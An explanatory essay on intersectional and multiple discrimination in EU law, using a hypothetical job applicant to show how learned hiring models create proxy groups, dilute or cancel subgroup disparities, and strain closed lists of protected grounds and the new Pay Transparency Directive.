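# Intersectional and multiple discrimination in EU law, and the groups that machine-learning models create

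## How EU non-discrimination law works and how a learned model sorts people

EU non-discrimination law forbids employers, public bodies and many sellers of goods and services from disadvantaging people because of listed characteristics, including sex, ethnic origin, religion and age. Lawyers call each of these characteristics a protected ground. The rules are mainly in directives, which are EU laws that every Member State must turn into national law. National courts apply that national law, and when they are unsure what a directive means, they ask the Court of Justice of the European Union.

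These rules fit some people badly. A person may be disadvantaged only because of a combination of two grounds, which lawyers call intersectional discrimination. Or a computer program may place her in a group it has created from people's data, and that group may have nothing to do with sex, ethnic origin or any other ground on the list. To understand the difficulty, it helps to know how a court handles an ordinary case and how such a program works.

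### Four directives and the gaps between them

The broadest of the main directives is *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually known as the Racial Equality Directive. It forbids discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin in work, vocational training, social protection, healthcare, education and the supply of goods and services, including housing. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), the Employment Equality Directive, followed five months later. It covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment, occupation and vocational training.

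Separate directives cover sex discrimination in different areas. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) covers work, including pay and occupational pensions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) covers goods and services, but not education or the content of media and advertising. A 1978 directive covers state social security.

| Protected ground | Work and vocational training | State social security | School education | Goods and services |
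|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes, under the 1978 directive | No | Yes, except media and advertising content |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | No | No |

The directives protect the four grounds in the bottom row only in employment, so a landlord who turns a tenant away because she is Muslim breaches none of them, whereas turning her away because of her Moroccan origin would breach the Racial Equality Directive. The European Commission proposed in 2008 to extend protection on the four grounds beyond employment, but the Council has never adopted the text, and the course documents of the Academy of European Law in Trier still listed it under "Proposals" this January (ERA, 2026). Nationality is missing from the table because both directives of 2000 expressly exclude differences of treatment based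 on it.

The directives set a minimum, and national parliaments may go further. *A comparative analysis of non-discrimination law in Europe 2025* (Chopin and Germaine, 2026), a survey by the EU's network of legal experts, reports that all 27 Member States have done so in some way. Many, for example, forbid discrimination in schools on all the grounds of the 2000 directives. The table therefore shows what EU law guarantees everywhere, and a claimant in Spain or France may well have more protection under national law.

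### A refused job application

Suppose a transport company in Utrecht advertises for a route planner, and 100 men and 100 women apply, all equally qualified. One of them is Samira, a woman of Moroccan origin who spent two years out of paid work while her children were small. The company does not invite her to an interview.

If the manager put Samira's application aside when he saw her surname, the company directly discriminated against her, because it treated her less favourably, on a protected ground, than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". That other person is the comparator. Samira can point to a candidate with a similar CV and a Dutch surname who got an interview, or to someone who applied for the same job last year. She can also argue from a hypothetical candidate, identical to her except for ethnic origin, which helps when no suitable real comparator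 exists. French legislation leaves out the hypothetical comparator, though Chopin and Germaine note that French courts use one.

The company cannot justify direct discrimination with a sensible business reason. It can rely only on the explicit exceptions in the directives, most of which are narrow. An employer may, for instance, require a characteristic that is a "genuine and determining occupational requirement" for the job, and a church may require a particular faith for some posts. The rules on age are much more lenient. Member States may allow differences of treatment by age wherever a legitimate aim, such as an employment policy, objectively justifies them. The Employment Equality Directive lists as an example a maximum recruitment age based on the training that the post requires.

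In a second version of the case, the manager never looked at surnames, but the company rejects every applicant with a gap of more than a year in their employment record. Among the applicants, 40 of the 100 women have such a gap and only 10 of the 100 men. This is the pattern of indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of one sex, or of a certain ethnic origin, religion or age, at a particular disadvantage compared with others. It does not require intent. The comparison is now between women and men as groups, rather than between Samira and one other candidate.

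The law allows a general justification for indirect discrimination. The company has to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. It might argue that planners must know the current routing software. A court could accept that aim and still ask why a short test would not work as well, since a test would let through the women who had kept their skills up.

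The directives don't specify how big the difference between the groups must be. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) describe how judges decide this case by case, along with which groups to compare and how much weight to give statistics. They call this approach "contextual equality" and regard its flexibility as deliberate and, on the whole, a virtue. However, it leaves companies without a fixed threshold they can program into their software to ensure compliance.

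Samira's more immediate problem is that she does not know why she was turned down. The motive often "exists only in the mind of the defendant", as the FRA and Council of Europe's *Handbook on European non-discrimination law* (2018) puts it in a passage reprinted in LawEuro's *Shifting the burden of proof* (2019). All four directives therefore split the burden of proof. Samira must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. She might show that the company interviewed men with weaker CVs, or produce the figures of 40 and 10, since national rules may admit statistics as evidence. The company must then prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment, and if it cannot, she wins. The shift does not apply in criminal proceedings, and Member States need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts.

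### Closed lists and open lists

Samira can rely on the directives only if her disadvantage is tied to a ground they name. If the company had rejected her because of the football club she supports, she could not have used them, however arbitrary the reason, unless the club was a proxy for something like ethnic origin or religion. The lists of grounds are closed, so courts may interpret the listed grounds but may not add new ones, and the Court of Justice has refused to add any. Interpretation still leaves some room, because neither of the 2000 directives defines its grounds and judges have had to decide what counts as ethnic origin or disability.

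Other European texts use open lists, in which the grounds are only examples. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009, prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race or colour. Its list includes grounds that no directive contains, among them genetic features, language and property. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights also begins its list with "any ground such as" and ends it with "or other status". *Multiple and intersectional discrimination in the case law of the European Courts* (Xenidis, 2019) sets this list beside the EU's shorter one. The Convention belongs to the Council of Europe, which is larger than the EU and has its own court in Strasbourg.

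The open lists in the Charter and Article 14 don't fill every gap, because both texts have limits that the directives lack. The Charter binds the EU institutions, and the Member States only when they implement EU law. Article 14 protects people from discrimination in their enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, such as the right to private life, and a claimant brings the case against a state. Neither gives Samira as simple a route against a private transport company as the directives do.

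National lists of protected grounds vary widely. According to Chopin and Germaine, Romania's ends with "any other criterion" and Slovenia's with "any other personal characteristic". France's list has no such ending, but it includes a person's surname, where they live and where they bank, which closely match the kinds of data that companies feed into software.

With a closed list of protected grounds, a company knows in advance which distinctions may bring it before a court, and a legislature has decided which kinds of disadvantage are serious enough to forbid. An open list lets judges respond to a kind of unfairness that nobody had thought of when the law was written, but with less certainty for everyone else. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, point out that exemptions can also be open or closed. EU law on direct discrimination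 has a fixed list of grounds and a fixed list of exemptions, while the justification for indirect discrimination is open.

### What a learned model does

Suppose next that the company stops reading applications by hand and buys software to rank them. A programmer could write the ranking rules, such as two points for a diploma and minus three for a gap. If the software uses a learned model, it instead derives the rules from past data, in roughly these steps.

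1. The company collects past cases with known outcomes, say last year's applications, each marked "invited" or "not invited".
2. It describes every applicant by a set of features, which are facts written as numbers: years of experience, diploma or not, gap or not, postcode.
3. A training procedure searches for the rule that best reproduces the past outcomes from the features. In a simple model the rule is a weighted sum, score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a feature and each w is the weight that training has given it. Other models use far more tangled formulas for the same purpose.
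4. The company applies the rule to each new applicant, gets a score, and invites those above a cut-off that it has chosen.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain this with a spam filter trained on a million emails that people have already marked as spam or not, and a bank that uses old loans to predict whether a new customer will repay. Both use the same method, but the bank's model decides something about a person, and the past lending it was trained on may have been unfair.

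In the 1980s a London medical school used a program that an employee had written to copy the choices of its human selectors. To match those choices accurately, he gave negative weights to being female and to being non-Caucasian, and the Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated unlawfully. Anyone who opened the program could read these weights and delete them. With a learned model, removing sex and ethnic origin from the data before training does not reliably have the same effect.

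An example shows why this fails. Suppose last year's file also held 100 men and 100 women, equally qualified, and 10 of the men and 40 of the women had a career gap. The selectors ignored gaps but preferred men, inviting 60 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. Of the 50 people with a gap, they invited 6 men and 12 women, or 36 per cent. Of the 150 without a gap, they invited 54 men and 18 women, or 48 per cent. The company now deletes the column for sex and trains a model on the rest. Because people with a gap were invited less often, training gives gaps a negative weight. If the cut-off is 40 per cent and nothing else distinguishes the applicants, the model rejects everyone with a gap, 40 women and 10 men. This is the same rule that Samira challenged earlier, although this time no one at the company came up with it.

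The career gap has become a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected ground because it correlates with it. Deleting the gap as well would not help for long, because part-time work, first names and hobbies also differ between men and women. Features that are harmless individually can also form a proxy together. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine that 90 per cent of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A company that wanted to exclude dark-skinned applicants could exclude this group without mentioning skin colour. If a company that wants to be fair deletes its data on sex, it can no longer count how many women its model rejects.

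A court would still treat a career gap as a neutral criterion, so Samira would normally plead indirect discrimination, and the company could try to justify the model as it tried to justify the rule. If the company had picked the proxy in order to keep women out, she would have a case of direct discrimination. But first she has to find out that the model disadvantaged her, which is difficult. People used to notice discrimination because of a remark or an odd requirement, but a score contains no such clue, and Wachter and colleagues argue that those affected may never learn that they have been disadvantaged. Since 2023, Portugal has required employers to tell job applicants when they use algorithms, so applicants there at least know that there is something to ask about.

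So far the model has only disadvantaged women in a new way, and the law has a name for that. Suppose instead that it scores men of Moroccan origin like other men and women of Dutch origin like other women, and gives lower scores only to women of Moroccan origin. Can Samira rely on the directives when only the combination of two listed grounds explains her rejection? Or suppose that the model gives lower scores to people who applied late at night from a particular web browser. Dutch insurers have made a similar distinction, charging more for car insurance when the customer's house number contained a letter, as in 4A or 20C, and a house number is not a protected ground. Can Samira rely on the directives when the group the model has put her in matches no listed ground?

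## The difference between multiple and intersectional discrimination

If the software marks down only women of Moroccan origin, Samira is in much the same position as five Black women who sued General Motors in Missouri in the 1970s. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. In a later recession it laid off staff by seniority, and all the Black women who had joined after 1970 lost their jobs. The five sued as Black women under Title VII, the US federal ban on employment discrimination, arguing that the seniority system prolonged the effects of the earlier exclusion.

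In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), the court allowed the plaintiffs, who were black women, to claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed because General Motors had hired women for years before 1964, although those women were white. The court dismissed the race claim and suggested joining it to another race case against the company. The plaintiffs objected that their case was not purely about race, but the court reasoned that if "black women" became a protected class, new classes would multiply by "permutation and combination" and open a "Pandora's box".

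The American law professor Crenshaw (1989) coined the term intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, which criticizes this case and two others. In her reading, the court measured sex discrimination by the experience of white women and race discrimination by that of Black men, so the law protected Black women only as far as their experience matched that of either group. She noted that white men who sue for reverse discrimination also rely on two characteristics at once, since their employers have usually treated white women and Black men well. Yet she found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim because it combined race and sex. Some American courts had already taken a different view from the Missouri court, and she cites a federal appeals court that accepted in 1980 that Title VII protects Black women.

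Courts also made the opposite mistake. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopter* (1983), a Black woman complained that the company had passed her over for promotion, and she had figures showing a large disparity between men and women. The court would not let her represent all women at the company because she had complained of discrimination only as a Black woman. She could therefore rely only on statistics about Black women.

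Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where one driver or several may have caused an accident, and the skid marks do not always show which. A Black woman may suffer the same discrimination as white women, the same discrimination as Black men, or both at once. She may also suffer discrimination as a Black woman, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Crenshaw criticized the courts for expecting the harm to come from only one direction.

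### Sequential, additive and intersectional discrimination

Crenshaw wrote about race and sex in American law. The Finnish lawyer Makkonen (2002), in *Multiple, Compound and Intersectional Discrimination*, applied the idea to all protected grounds and sorted cases by how the grounds work together. Later writers have largely kept his distinctions but changed some of the names.

Sequential discrimination happens on several occasions, each time on one ground. In Makkonen's example, a disabled woman loses a highly skilled job because she is a woman and, at another time, cannot get her wheelchair into a public office building. She has two ordinary claims, and a court can decide each on its own ground. But deciding them separately overlooks the fact that repeated incidents often add up to a worse experience than the same incidents considered separately. Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi (2023), in *Multi-dimensional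 discrimination in Law and Machine Learning*, describe a version within one hiring procedure. An older disabled woman may meet bias about her sex when the firm reads her CV, about her disability in the assessment and about her age at the interview. A court, however, would concentrate on the final decision.

Additive discrimination happens on one occasion, and each ground contributes its own disadvantage. Makkonen, who called it "compound", describes an immigrant woman in a segregated labour market, where employers consider some jobs suitable only for men and leave only some jobs to immigrants. Suppose that 40 of 100 vacancies are open to women and 30 to immigrants, and that the two restrictions are independent. A native woman can then apply for 40 jobs, an immigrant man for 30, and an immigrant woman for about 12. The restrictions multiply (0.4 × 0.3), although this type of discrimination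 is still called additive. The immigrant woman can prove the first restriction by comparing herself with immigrant men, and the second by comparing herself with native women, provided the court accepts that the second restriction concerns ethnic origin.

Makkonen also describes a related case he calls overlapping discrimination. For example, a firm secretly refuses to hire immigrants or disabled people, and it turns away a disabled immigrant. Either characteristic would have been enough to exclude the applicant. If the manager stopped reading the application after noticing one, the other played no part, and an outsider would find it hard to establish which one led to the rejection.

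In intersectional discrimination, the grounds produce the disadvantage together, and the claimant cannot split it into one claim per ground. Howard (2024), in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law*, gives the example of an employer who refuses to hire young women because they are likely to have children and take maternity leave. The employer can answer a claim of age discrimination by pointing to the young men it employs, and a claim of sex discrimination by pointing to the older women.

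Howard concludes that both claims would fail, but this depends on the comparator. A young man with the same CV would have got the job, so if the court compares her with him, her sex claim looks strong without any theory of intersectionality. The claim is weaker if the court compares women in general with men in general, or accepts the older women as proof that sex made no difference. General Motors used the second kind of argument to defeat the sex discrimination claim against it.

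Makkonen adds that a combination can have a "trigger effect". A manager may have nothing against women or immigrants and still reject immigrant women, because the combination evokes a stereotype that neither characteristic evokes alone. A model trained on that manager's past decisions could likewise give lower scores only to women of Moroccan origin.

### Conflicting names

Lawyers do not agree on what to call discrimination on more than one ground. The preambles of the two directives of 2000 mention that women are often the victims of "multiple discrimination", but neither directive defines the term. Howard lists later texts, including Commission communications of 2008 and 2014, that also use "multiple" as the general term. A European Parliament motion of 2021 reserves "multiple" for cases in which each type of discrimination "can be proved and treated independently", and uses "intersectional"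 where the grounds are intertwined. The young woman refused a job is therefore a victim of multiple discrimination in the older usage, but not in the motion's.

Scholars also disagree about the terms. Xenidis (2018) reports in *Multiple Discrimination in EU Anti-Discrimination Law* that most treat "multiple" as an umbrella term, as does the European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU agency. Makkonen preferred "intersectional" as the umbrella term and wanted to confine "multiple" to sequential cases, because it suggests arithmetic. Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court of Justice as Advocate General in the *Parris* case, called "multiple" misleading because, in her view, it suggests two differences of treatment, each unlawful by itself.

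The terms also have different histories. "Multiple discrimination" spread through United Nations conferences and EU institutions, while "intersectionality" comes from Black feminism, and Xenidis reports a debate about whether the European discussion has removed its political content. For a claimant, the practical question is how a court would interpret the statute. A national law against "multiple discrimination" would add to Samira's existing protection only if the court read the term broadly.

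*Preventing and Combating Intersectional Discrimination in Europe* (2026), which the Council of Europe prepared with the Oxford legal scholar Shreya Atrey, defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on a combination of two or more grounds, which is qualitatively distinct and reflects "both similar and unique patterns of group disadvantage". It recommends that the Council's 46 member states write "intersectional discrimination" into their laws. States that prefer to keep "multiple discrimination" should define it to include the intersectional kind. EU legislation has defined intersectional discrimination since 2023, but only for combinations that include sex.

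The word "similar" matters because the Parliament's motion stresses only that the result is unique. A Roma woman may share some disadvantages with Roma men and some with other women, and face others that neither group faces. The study draws this as two overlapping circles, gender and ethnicity, but acknowledges that the diagram wrongly suggests that pure gender discrimination exists outside the overlap. Under this definition, Moore had no reason to choose between speaking as a woman and as a Black woman, and the figures for all women at Hughes would have been relevant to her case.

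### Dilution and cancellation

The choice of comparison matters most in indirect discrimination. Claimants usually use a single-ground test, which compares groups on one protected ground at a time. Suppose an employer has 160 applicants, 40 for each combination of sex and age group. It hires 2 of the young women and 20 people from each of the other three groups.

| | Young | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
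| Women | 2 of 40 (5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 22 of 80 (27.5%) |
| Men | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Both sexes | 22 of 80 (27.5%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 62 of 160 (38.75%) |

Someone who tests one ground at a time sees only the totals, which are 27.5 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men. That is a gap of 22.5 points, and the gap between young and older applicants is the same. But young women are 45 points behind everyone else. The gap between women and men is half that size because older women did as well as men.

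The apparent gap is the real gap multiplied by the share of the women who are young. If only one female applicant in ten were young, the rate for women would be 45.5 per cent and the gap 4.5 points, which a court might well attribute to chance. These rates would also satisfy a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, because 45.5 is 91 per cent of 50. The combined rate for women can also support a claim by someone outside the disadvantaged group. In the original example, an older woman whom the employer rejected could cite the rates of 27.5 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men, although older women did no worse than men.

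Disadvantages can also cancel out completely. Roy and colleagues imagine that police detain 100 suspects in a raid and use a model to label each of them "drug trafficker" or "innocent". The table shows how many people in each group the model labels as traffickers.

| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 of 40 (75%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Women | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
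| Total | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The model flags exactly half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black suspects and half of the white suspects, so it passes a test on sex and a test on race. But it flags every white woman and no white man.

With four groups of equal size, a little algebra shows exactly when this can happen. Call the hiring rates of young women, young men, older women and older men a, b, c and d. The rate for women is (a + c)/2 and the rate for men is (b + d)/2, so the sex gap is zero when a + c = b + d. The age gap is zero when a + b = c + d. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c − b = b − c, so b = c, and it follows that a = d. Both gaps vanish only if young women fare exactly like older men, and young men exactly like older women. (The groups of suspects are unequal in size, which is why 75 per cent of Black men can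 balance 100 per cent of white women.)

A disadvantage that falls on one group alone therefore always remains in the totals, however diluted. But an employer who is trying to pass both tests can make it cancel out. In the hiring example, he could raise the rate for young women to 50 per cent, or he could instead cut the number of older men he hires from 20 to 2. With the second option, women, men, young people and older people would all have a rate of 27.5 per cent, but the rate for young women would not change.

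Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. Their example is a model that accepts only Black men and white women, in a population where the four groups are equally large. They found similar but less stark gaps when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for correcting a model often equalised results for each ground separately but left substantial gaps between combined groups. This is to be expected, because a training procedure with targets only for sex and for race has no target for Black women in particular.

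### Testing every subgroup

The obvious remedy is to test the combinations too. Write P(+ | g) for the share of group g that receives the positive decision, say an interview. For each ground, the single-ground test computes

gap = P(+ | g) − P(+ | not g)

and the decisions pass if no gap is larger than some tolerance, ε. A subgroup test does the same for every combination s of the grounds, for instance by comparing its rate with the rate for everybody:

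gap = | P(+ | s) − P(+) |

For the young women in the hiring example this is the difference between 5 and 38.75 per cent, or 33.75 points. Kearns and colleagues then multiply the gap by the subgroup's share of the population, P(s), and require that

P(s) × | P(+) − P(+ | s) | ≤ γ

where γ is again a tolerance. Young women are a quarter of the applicants, so their score is 0.25 × 0.3375, or about 0.084, while each of the other groups scores 0.028. Among the suspects, the white women score 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The Black men also score 0.10, because there are twice as many of them and their rate is half as far from the average.

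Kearns and colleagues also have a version for false accusations, which compares only the share of innocent people in each group that the model flags. This share matters more to the suspects.

The weighting stops a handful of people from dominating the result by chance, but it can also hide how a small group is treated. Suppose a subgroup makes up 1.23 per cent of applicants and the employer rejects all of them, while accepting half of the applicants overall. The subgroup's score is about 0.006, so with a tolerance of 0.01 the employer passes the test. Roy and colleagues report this criticism and describe measures that leave the weight out. One divides the lowest subgroup rate by the highest and subtracts the result from 1. That gives 0.9 for the earlier hiring example and 1, the worst possible score, for the suspects.

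The unweighted measures seem better suited to a legal claim. The directives do not give an applicant weaker protection just because few people share her characteristics, so a company could satisfy the weighted test and still discriminate unlawfully against Samira. The weighted test is more useful to an auditor who has to decide where to look first.

### Too many subgroups and too few people

The number of subgroups to test grows quickly with the number of grounds. With k grounds of two values each, there are 2^k subgroups: 8 for three grounds, 64 for six and 1,024 for ten. Most grounds have more than two values, so the real numbers are higher.

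Combining protected characteristics can leave some subgroups with very few people, even in a large dataset. Roy and colleagues examine the Adult dataset, a standard collection of records on about 45,000 people that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They reduce race, sex and age to two values each, which gives eight subgroups. Older white men make up just over half the dataset, with 22,856 members. There are only 555 young Black women, or 1.23 per cent, and 9 of them earn more than $50,000. A model therefore has nine examples from which to learn to recognise high-earning young Black women, and anyone checking how well it does so has the same nine. According to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), this is why developers cannot simply treat each combination as a new protected ground and apply the existing single-ground methods.

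Kearns and colleagues are less worried about the statistics, because the amount of data needed to estimate all 2^k figures to a given accuracy grows only in proportion to k. This holds for quantities that describe the whole population, like their weighted score, but it does not make the hiring rate within a subgroup of four people reliable. They are more concerned about computation, and prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is, in the worst case, as hard as some learning problems that computer scientists regard as intractable. In practice, ordinary learning methods worked well enough for them to train fairer models on a dataset with 18 protected attributes.

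Chance is the larger problem in court. Suppose an employer has 64 applicants who differ on four yes-or-no grounds, with four people in each of the 16 subgroups, and decides every application by tossing a coin. The chance that a particular subgroup gets no jobs is 1 in 16, so on average one of the 16 subgroups will get none. Its members will have a striking statistic even though the employer did not discriminate against them.

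*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the point at which the uncertainty is larger than the gap being measured. It proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. This requires a confidence interval, a range of values for the gap that are compatible with the data. If the range includes zero, the gap counts as zero. If not, the measure is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the range. For the young women in the hiring example, a textbook 95 per cent interval for their gap with the other applicants runs from about 34 to 56 points, so the measure is about 34. For a subgroup of four in which nobody got a job, a suitable interval would include zero, so the gap would count as zero.

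A score of zero on this measure means that there is too little data to show a gap, but a company could easily present it as proof that there is none. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), auditors who ignore the uncertainty sometimes mistake random variation for bias and sometimes overlook small but real disparities in large groups.

In Moore's 1983 case, the court allowed her to use only statistics on Black women. It then observed that promoting two of them to supervisor would have brought the company up to the expected number, and refused to treat the shortfall as evidence of discrimination. Crenshaw argues that the court had created the small sample itself by refusing to let Moore use the figures for all women.

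*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) proposes testing each ground separately, along with any subgroup large enough to give a reliable result. This compromise would have helped Moore a little. The smallest groups, often the people for whom the theory was developed, would have no statistical protection of their own. They would need other evidence, such as testimony, internal emails or a comparison with one well-chosen candidate. Makkonen argues that statistics alone cannot establish who is a victim, and that researchers should also use interviews and the accounts of those affected.

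### Objections to combining grounds

The Missouri court's worry about opening a Pandora's box persists. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a typical survey that might offer 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. These make 2,520 combinations, and it is unclear on what principle anyone should stop dividing. Kearns and colleagues note that if a model had to be fair to every possible group, no imperfect model could pass, because it would be unfair to the group of people it misjudged. They propose testing only groups that can be described in terms of protected attributes, which still leaves a great many.

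This objection is much stronger against an auditor than against a court. An auditor certifying a model has to decide which of the 2,520 combinations to check. A court hears one claimant with one combination and does not have to rule on the other 2,519. Under a closed list, she can combine only grounds the legislature has already chosen. Under the Council of Europe study's approach, she must also show a pattern of group disadvantage, not just a rare set of characteristics and a bad outcome.

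A political version of the objection is that combined grounds split people into ever smaller groups with little in common, which weakens movements that depend on numbers. Crenshaw thinks combined grounds can instead bring people together. Black women at Hughes had reason to challenge the whole promotion system, which also disadvantaged white women and Black men, but the court kept these groups apart. Makkonen warns that officials may turn the combinations into new stereotypes, such as the assumption that all Muslim women are oppressed, and miss people outside the expected groups. He recommends using the intersectional approach alongside the older ones.

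Critics also complain that intersectionality has no settled method. The Council of Europe study lists this among the main challenges, along with the reply of some feminist scholars that an open-ended theory can adapt to different contexts. That flexibility may suit academic work, but a judge has to know what the claimant must prove. The study is more helpful on procedure. It warns that claimants may fail if courts insist on an actual comparator, if nobody has collected figures by sex and ethnic origin together, or if claimants must prove discrimination on each ground and then again on the combination. For the young woman refused a job, a simple and workable method could be to compare her with young men and with older women, and ask the employer to explain why she did worse than both.

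Even then, a difficulty remains because courts do not examine all grounds equally strictly. EU law allows employers to justify treating people differently by age much more easily than by sex. If the young woman combines the two grounds, it is unclear which standard applies. The study warns that courts may apply the weaker one by default, leaving her worse off for having mentioned her age. Kokott suggested in *Parris* that the justification test for indirect discrimination should be stricter when grounds combine.

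Some cases do not fit the categories. In a German study by Doris Weichselbaumer, employers were less likely to interview women with Turkish names than women with German names, and even less likely if the women with Turkish names wore headscarves. Howard observes that one can call this additive, because religion is added to ethnic origin, or intersectional, because the combination matters. She also doubts that an intersectional case must always fail on each ground separately. She cites a former police officer whose pension was smaller because of an old sanction for an offence. The law had treated that offence more severely when gay men committed it than when lesbians or heterosexuals did. Being male and being gay both mattered, but the Court of Justice found his claim on sexual orientation alone sufficient.

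She proposes letting people claim on a combination of grounds, so that courts no longer need to decide whether a case is additive or intersectional. This would remove most of the difficulty when someone brings a claim, though a judge setting compensation might still want to know whether there was one wrong or two. A legislature or court would also have to allow such claims, and in *Parris* the Court of Justice declined to do so.

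## What EU and national legislation says about combined grounds

Before 2023, no EU directive contained a rule on combined grounds. The two directives of 2000 mention the subject only in their preambles. Recital 14 of the Racial Equality Directive and recital 3 of the Employment Equality Directive call for equality between men and women, "especially since women are often the victims of multiple ...".

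Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles, in which a legislature gives its reasons. Judges use them to interpret unclear articles. In *Nilsson*, a 1998 case about cattle breeding, the Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify reading an article against its clear wording. Samira could cite recital 14 to support a generous interpretation of the Racial Equality Directive, but she could not sue on the recital alone. The recital also gives limited help with interpretation, because it does not define multiple discrimination and mentions only women. Xenidis concluded in 2018 that the two recitals lack conceptual clarity, and that neither EU legislation nor the Court had dealt adequately with the problem.

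In a 2014 report, which Howard cites, the European Commission acknowledged that the directives have no specific provisions on multiple discrimination but maintained that they "already allow a combination of two or more grounds" to be tackled in the same situation. This opinion carries some weight because the Commission had proposed both directives, but it does not bind any court, and the Court of Justice did not follow it in *Parris* (2016).

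### The proposal of 2008

Even a court that accepted combined grounds could be limited by gaps in the directives. Suppose a landlord accepts non-Muslim tenants of Moroccan origin and Muslim tenants of Dutch origin, but refuses Muslims of Moroccan origin. No directive covers religion in housing, so the court could rely only on ethnic origin.

The Commission's 2008 proposal would close this gap by extending the four grounds of the Employment Equality Directive to social protection, education, and goods and services, and could also introduce a rule on combined grounds. Howard reports that the Council's 2017 version included multiple discrimination and defined direct and indirect discrimination as occurring on one or more grounds. It also recognised that discrimination on the four grounds may "be compounded by or intersect with" discrimination on grounds such as sex and ethnic origin.

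Every government in the Council must agree to the proposal. In February 2025 a majority of Member States supported the compromise text, but a few days later the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. According to a Council progress report, nine Member States asked the Commission to reconsider that month, and 13 did so in March. By July the Commission had changed its mind (Euronews, 2025). The European Disability Forum's *Good news on Equal Treatment Directive* named Germany, Italy and Czechia as the most recent opponents.

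The proposal was not on the official list of withdrawals in October 2025, and the European Commission told ministers that it was among the priority files for 2026. According to a later report by the Council of the EU, Denmark held two working-party meetings and a series of bilateral talks while it chaired the Council in the second half of 2025, but was still looking for unanimity. The lack of unanimity has blocked the proposal since 2008.

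### The definition in the Pay Transparency Directive

Equal pay laws are easier to pass because Article 157(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments legislate on equal treatment of men and women at work, so no single government can veto them. The Parliament and the Council used this route in 2023 to adopt Directive (EU) 2023/970, usually called the Pay Transparency Directive.

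Under Article 3(2), discrimination for the purposes of the directive includes intersectional discrimination, defined as "discrimination based on a combination of sex and any other ground or grounds" protected under the two directives of 2000. Three or more grounds can combine, but sex must be one of them.

The definition in Article 3(2)(e) is broader than most academic ones in that it requires only a combination of grounds, not the unique or distinct result that the Parliament's motion and the Council of Europe study require. On its wording, it would cover an immigrant woman who earns less partly because she is a woman and partly because she is an immigrant, although lawyers would call her case additive. A judge would not have to decide which type of case it was before hearing the claim, which is the simplification Howard wanted for EU law generally.

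### A pay claim under the new definition

Suppose the transport company had hired Samira. It has 300 employees, of whom 100 are route planners doing the same work, 50 men and 50 women. Ten women of Moroccan origin, including Samira, earn €17 an hour. All the other planners, including the men of Moroccan origin, earn €20.

The directive gives Samira the right to ask in writing for her own pay level and for the average pay of women and of men who do the same work. The company has two months to reply. She learns that the men earn €20 on average and the women €19.40. The company must not stop her colleagues from telling her what they earn for the purpose of enforcing equal pay, and she could find out which women earn less by asking them.

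If she sues, the company will argue that sex cannot be the reason, because 40 of its 50 women earn the same as the men, and that ethnic origin cannot be the reason, because men of Moroccan origin earn the full rate. The new definition undermines this defence because it covers discrimination based on the combination of sex and ethnic origin.

In recital 25, the European Parliament and Council of the EU say that courts should take the combination into account when deciding whether discrimination exists, who the right comparator is, whether a measure is proportionate, and what compensation to award or penalty to impose. A judge could compare Samira with a man of Dutch origin, who differs from her on both grounds. If no real comparator existed, Samira could use statistics or a hypothetical comparator.

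However, Article 3(1) still defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment "on grounds of sex", and indirect discrimination as a disadvantage for one sex compared with the other. If a court applied the second definition literally to a neutral pay rule, it would compare all 50 women with all 50 men and find a gap of 3 per cent, although Samira's own gap is 15 per cent. The better interpretation is that Article 3(2)(e) adds to these definitions and recital 25 explains how, because otherwise the new provision would have very little effect in cases of indirect discrimination. The articles do not state this explicitly, and some national judges will probably refer the question to the Court of Justice.

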